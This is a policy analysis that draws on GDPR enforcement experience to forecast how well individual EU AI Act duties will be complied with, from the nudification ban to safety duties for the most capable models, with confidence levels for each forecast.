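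The biggest obstacle to enforcing most high-risk duties is that the evidence is private. The British regulator could reload 585 websites to see whether they had changed. But an authority that doubts a provider's risk file has to request it, read it and perhaps repeat the tests, so it will check far fewer companies.

The worst harm from AI may also be too rare to count. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of a disastrous accident in any year, and the AI Act halves that chance. The probability of ten years without an accident at any of them is:

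- without the Act: 0.98^50 = 36%
- with the Act: 0.99^50 = 61%

Ten years without a serious incident would be quite likely whether or not the AI Act worked, and would favour the view that it had worked by odds of only about 5 to 3. By contrast, a crawler can detect a change of a few percentage points across thousands of cookie banners. A developer could skip a safety test for years and see nothing go wrong, so it will not learn to comply from experience alone.

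### Are consent banners typical of the GDPR?

Researchers have studied consent banners heavily, partly because anyone can see them by opening a web page. But banners are unusual in that they fall mainly under ePrivacy law, so eight years of research on them may reveal little about the GDPR as a whole.

The resulting bias could make the GDPR look better than it was, if companies comply first with what outsiders can see, or worse, if they resist most where a rule costs them money. Few duties cost an advertising-funded website as much as a working reject button on its banner. Data security, for instance, protects the company as well as its customers, and privacy professionals rated it among the most useful GDPR duties.

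Evidence from outside the web is thinner but also mixed. European companies came to store less data than similar American ones, but many of the EU institutions' impact assessments neglected the risks to people. Banners therefore don't look like an extreme case.

The objection is stronger against the lessons about enforcement, because nearly all the campaigns that measurably succeeded concerned something visible on a screen. Forecasts therefore deserve less confidence for duties where only the company can see whether it complies.

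### Who can complain, and what happens next

Complaints from outside the authorities drove many of the GDPR's largest cases. The two laws give complainants very different tools.

| What someone can do | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to an authority | Article 77: yes, about the use of their own data | Article 85: anyone can, including a company |
| Go to court if the authority does nothing | Article 78: yes, after three months without news | No such right in the Act |
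| Sue the company for breaking the law | Article 79: yes | No such right in the Act, though other laws may help |
| Have an organisation act for them | Article 80: yes, and some countries let it act without being asked | Only through the EU's rules on consumer group actions |

The AI Act lets each market surveillance authority handle complaints under its own procedures and gives the complainant no right to a decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*).

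The AI Act's right to complain is broader than the GDPR's in one respect. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, calls the Act's rights limited compared with the GDPR's, but notes that a complainant needs no specific interest in the case. A trade union could complain about a hiring tool that none of its members has encountered, and a company that had paid for proper testing could complain about a competitor that hadn't. Competitors seldom complained under the GDPR, and they may understand a product better than any job applicant does.

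The European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the AI Act's preamble, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. That is doubtful for a job applicant rejected by software. She could sue the employer for discrimination, but she would first have to learn that software had screened her and find evidence that it treated her unfairly. Another AI Act right, listed in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, may help her by entitling her to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems. It will be of little use before the high-risk rules apply.

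Group actions fill part of the gap. The Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations go to court for consumers, and the European Commission's *Article 110* adds the AI Act to the laws it covers, which already included the GDPR. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this addition took effect when the Omnibus entered into force in July 2026. The directive could help people who were refused a loan by a bank's software, but it probably won't help job applicants or people claiming benefits, because they are not acting as consumers.

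The AI Omnibus also lets the AI Office act on a complaint about a system it supervises. If a national authority asks it to look into such a system, the office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The office does not have to reply to a complaint from a union, so a union with a good case may do better to persuade its national authority to make the request.

These weaknesses make duties that protect individuals, such as fair hiring, less likely to work. They matter less for the safety of the most capable models, because even a determined campaigner would rarely have the evidence to support a complaint.

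### What others have predicted

Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, compared the GDPR with the June 2023 draft of the AI Act and expected enforcement to be difficult. The draft let AI companies define much of their own risk mitigation and documentation. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo suspected that lawmakers chose this approach because regulators lacked the technical knowledge to define these requirements themselves.

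Penalising a model developer seems easier under the GDPR than under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, an authority only has to show that the developer trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis. Wolff and colleagues found it much less clear what an authority would have to prove under the AI Act about a developer's failure to reduce risks. They also pointed out that many of the largest GDPR fines had punished data breaches, which were already illegal under the previous law. They concluded that regulators may keep using the GDPR because they know it, and leave the AI Act largely symbolic.

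Later events support only part of this forecast. A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI, so the supposedly easier GDPR case proved hard to win. The evidence about fines came from research that ended in May 2020, before Meta's €1.2 billion fine over data transfers and the largest fines over advertising. The AI Office also used its new powers within weeks, but in its first requests it asked companies to describe what they do. The step Wolff and colleagues doubted, proving that a company reduced its risks too little, has not yet been tested.

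Zhou is more hopeful about the AI Act's structure. With a single supervisor for general-purpose models, national authorities can't interpret the rules for those models differently. Risk tiers should also save effort because AI authorities can concentrate on high-risk systems, while data protection authorities have to deal with violations of every size, such as a Hungarian bank's failure to erase a customer's incorrect phone number.

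A weakness in the argument about tiers is that providers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and authorities must find the mistakes. Authorities may save more time because they can choose their cases instead of deciding every complaint, but the same rule leaves complainants without an answer.

For high-risk systems, Zhou expects national differences to persist. Spain set up a single new authority, while Finland proposed dividing the work among ten existing ones. Under the GDPR, Germany, Spain and Italy imposed just over half of the 2,208 fines issued in the first three years, and Ireland and Luxembourg each imposed fewer than ten. Authorities also measured turnover differently. To calculate fines, Ireland used Twitter's annual report, while Norway relied on online articles about the dating app Grindr. When Zhou wrote, nobody had issued guidelines for calculating AI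 Act fines either.

Zhou also worried that authorities would keep their decisions private, so other companies could not learn from them. The AI Omnibus has since partly solved this problem. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office must publish each finding of a violation and each binding commitment, with the company's name and any penalty. National authorities have no equivalent duty under the Act.

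Corporate lawyers and privacy officers predict that GDPR experience will make complying with the AI Act easier. Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, told Bloomberg Government that the GDPR had given companies many of the tools they would need. Others cautioned that start-ups that had never handled personal data would have to begin from nothing, and Ikea's head of data expected managing suppliers to be harder than under the GDPR because AI models keep changing.

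This cost prediction is probably right for large companies, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will become safer. A company saves money if it can complete an AI assessment by adapting a GDPR form, but the new form will be weak if the old one was.

### Five questions for each duty

The GDPR's successes and failures suggest five questions to ask about an AI Act duty:

- Can an outsider see a violation?
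- Is the rule concrete enough to check without a long argument?
- Are there few companies to supervise, or a few suppliers that serve the rest?
- Does someone have both the reason and the information to complain?
- Would complying cost the company business?

The reject button did well on most of these. Anyone could see it and count the clicks needed to refuse, a few platforms supplied many of the banners, and campaigners were ready to complain. But it cost websites advertising revenue, which may be why it spread slowly until regulators applied pressure. Impact assessments did badly on the first four questions and often became box-ticking.

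The questions are only a rough guide. They don't explain, for instance, why so few of the companies that noyb warned made it easy to withdraw consent.

The confidence levels below are judgements, not results from a model. "High" means at least a four-in-five chance of being right, "medium" about a two-in-three chance, and "low" only slightly better than even.

### A full example: the ban on nudification tools

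The AI Act's newest prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It applies to systems built for that purpose, and to others that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

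The answers under a single rule can differ between an app that advertises that it can undress anyone in a photo and a popular general image generator whose developer never intended such use.

Outsiders can often tell the app's purpose from its advertising. A journalist could also upload a photo of a colleague who has agreed to the test and see whether the app requires proof of her consent. With the general tool, a tester could make the same request several times and record how often it refuses. That record would be direct evidence of a violation, because the legal test depends on whether the result is reproducible.

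Outsiders risk committing a crime if they test for child sexual abuse material in this way. The European Union allows exceptions for authorities and for safety testing where national law provides a defence, so this part of the ban depends more on checks by authorities and developers.

**Concreteness.** The rule is clear for the app. For the general tool, it depends on whether the safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer could argue that one failure in ten thousand attempts meets that standard, but not one in two.

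A small number of companies run the most popular general tools, and the AI Office supervises those tools whose company also built the underlying model. The dedicated apps are harder to reach because their makers may have no office in Europe and can return under a new name. As a last resort against a serious risk, EU market surveillance rules let authorities get listings removed from online platforms or access to a website restricted. This resembles working through the suppliers of consent banners, except that the platforms didn't make the product.

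People who find such images of themselves have a strong reason to complain, and the image itself is evidence. They may not know which tool produced it, but journalists and women's organisations can test the likely ones and file complaints themselves, because complainants don't need a personal stake.

The app has a commercial interest in not complying, because compliance would end its business. A large developer probably earns little from these images and could face a public scandal and a fine of up to 7% of its turnover.

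The popular general tools will therefore very probably adopt better safeguards and keep them (high confidence). Many dedicated apps will probably disappear from mainstream app stores but remain available elsewhere (medium confidence). The ban would then make abuse less convenient for casual users but do less to stop determined ones. A count of compliant companies would not show that difference, because the worst offenders are the least likely to be counted.

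### The remaining duties

#### Other prohibited practices

Most of the older prohibitions, such as the ban on emotion recognition at work, concern conduct inside an organisation. An authority can find companies that sell software for detecting employees' moods through their public websites, but it cannot easily see which employers use the software, and their staff may not know either.

The ban on emotion recognition at work is fairly concrete, but it exempts medical and safety uses, so a vendor could rename stress detection "fatigue monitoring" and keep selling it. Where unions and works councils exist, they are well able to bring complaints. Few employers depend on the technology, so most could give it up without much loss.

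Open sales for the banned purpose will probably decline, but some hidden or relabelled use will probably continue. Confidence in this prediction is medium because no study has measured how common the practice was before the ban.

#### Risk management for high-risk systems

The risk file for a CV-screening tool is private, and the requirement that remaining risks be acceptable is vague. Researchers could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, a long-established way to detect discrimination. This test would show whom the employer invited, but not whether the software or a recruiter caused any difference in treatment.

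The number of targets is less of a problem than it looks because many employers buy from the same vendors. Correcting one vendor's tool could protect applicants to hundreds of companies. Vendors also have some commercial reason to comply, since customers don't want software that exposes them to lawsuits or overlooks good candidates.

A provider of a high-risk AI system may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. It must protect the data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The AI Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, which removes one excuse for not testing for bias, but it does not oblige them to test.

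Under the AI Act, a provider that builds a hiring product on another company's model must agree in writing with that company on what information and technical access it will receive, and breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. Under the GDPR, large suppliers often dictated the terms of comparable contracts. The threat of a fine may give a small provider some bargaining power, but it doesn't make the supplier easier to replace.

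Most providers will probably produce a complete file and change little, although large vendors are likely to do more bias testing. Confidence in this prediction is medium and depends heavily on the missing standards. If the standards specify the test and an acceptable result, an inspector could check compliance with this duty much as the British regulator did with cookies.

#### The deployer's rights assessment

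A fundamental rights impact assessment is the AI Act duty most like a GDPR impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* excludes systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, from this duty. Deployers covered by it must send their results to an authority, which the GDPR seldom requires.

The law makes it easy to copy assessments. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may in similar cases rely on its own earlier assessments or on the provider's existing one. It may also reuse parts of its GDPR assessment, and the AI Omnibus requires the AI Office to offer its questionnaire for these assessments through an automated tool. A hundred towns that buy the same benefits software could all submit much the same answers from the supplier.

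That would save a lot of pointless work where the towns use the software in the same way. But one town might use the software only to sort claims, while another follows its recommendations on whom to investigate. The supplier's text would leave out this difference, which is the one that matters most to claimants.

This duty will very likely produce mainly documents. The most likely exceptions involve large public buyers with the kind of leverage the Dutch government had over Microsoft.

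#### Marks and labels on AI-generated content

Providers of generators must add the machine-readable marks, while deployers who publish deepfakes must add the visible labels.

Outsiders can check the marks almost as easily as they check cookies. A researcher could make 50 images with each of 20 popular generators and run all 1,000 through the relevant detectors. Only a few companies run the leading tools, and they lose little business by marking their output. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that companies can also use official guidelines and a voluntary code. Generators on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, so a fair test has only just become possible.

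Labels are much harder to check. A viewer who sees an unlabelled video has to know it is a deepfake to recognise the violation. Millions of people and organisations can publish deepfakes, and those who want to deceive others have a strong reason to leave the label off.

Most large generators will very likely mark their output. Reputable publishers will very likely use labels, while people who want to deceive won't. Compliance with the marking duty could therefore be among the most complete under the AI Act and still do little to reduce deception, especially if people can remove the marks or use a tool that doesn't add them.

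#### Model documentation

The training-data summary is public, unlike the technical file that developers keep for the AI Office. It also follows an official template and comes from a small group of companies, so it does well on three of the questions.

Authors and news publishers have the money and motive to challenge a poor summary of a model's training data. Their formal route for complaints is weak because Article 85 directs complaints to national authorities, which do not supervise models. The specific right to complain in Article 89 belongs to companies that build products on a model. But copyright holders can still write to the AI Office or go to court with what they find.

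That possibility may also lead developers to resist, because a precise list of sources could help a publisher sue. Nearly all major developers will probably publish a summary once the AI Office insists (high confidence), but many will stay vague about the sources that matter most to copyright holders (medium confidence). The second forecast is less certain because a single published decision could establish how much detail is enough.

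#### Safety duties for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. One supervisor oversees the few companies that have these duties. No other AI Act duty applies to so few companies, which is the best reason to expect these to have some effect.

In other respects, the AI Act's safety duties look less like the duties that worked under the GDPR. Outsiders can read a company's safety framework but can't see whether its staff followed it before a release. The Code of Practice describes a process more clearly than it defines an acceptable level of risk. People whom a failure might harm usually don't know about it beforehand, so they can't complain in advance. Whistleblowers could help, but the closest equivalent to noyb's role under the GDPR may be the independent scientific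 panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

Developers have commercial reasons both to adopt safety measures and to resist them. No developer wants its agents to break into another company, but extra weeks of testing can let a competitor release first. Developers are most likely to resist safety measures that would delay or limit their main product, much as Meta resisted changes to its advertising.

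The AI Office will probably obtain more testing and better access for outside evaluators than developers would have offered voluntarily. This is a low-confidence prediction because the GDPR offers little comparable evidence. The accident record may not show for decades whether the added testing and access make a severe accident less likely.

| Duty | Visible violation? | Concrete rule? | Few targets? | Able complainant? | Costs business? | Forecast | Confidence |
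|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification ban, large general tools | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little | Better safeguards | High |
| Nudification ban, dedicated apps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Fewer in mainstream stores, many elsewhere | Medium |
| Emotion recognition at work | Sales, not use | Mostly | No | Sometimes | A little | Fewer open sales, some hidden use | Medium |
| High-risk risk management | No | Not yet | Partly | Seldom | Some | Mostly documents, more bias testing by large vendors | Medium |
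| Deployer's rights assessment | Seldom | Only the form | No | Seldom | Little | Documents | High |
| Machine-readable marks | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Little | Most large generators comply | High |
| Deepfake labels | Seldom | Yes | No | Sometimes | For deceivers | Reputable publishers comply, deceivers don't | High |
| Training-data summary | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nearly all major developers publish one | High |
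| Useful detail in that summary | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Many stay vague | Medium |
| Safety of the most capable models | Seldom | Partly | Yes | Seldom | Some | More testing and outside access | Low |
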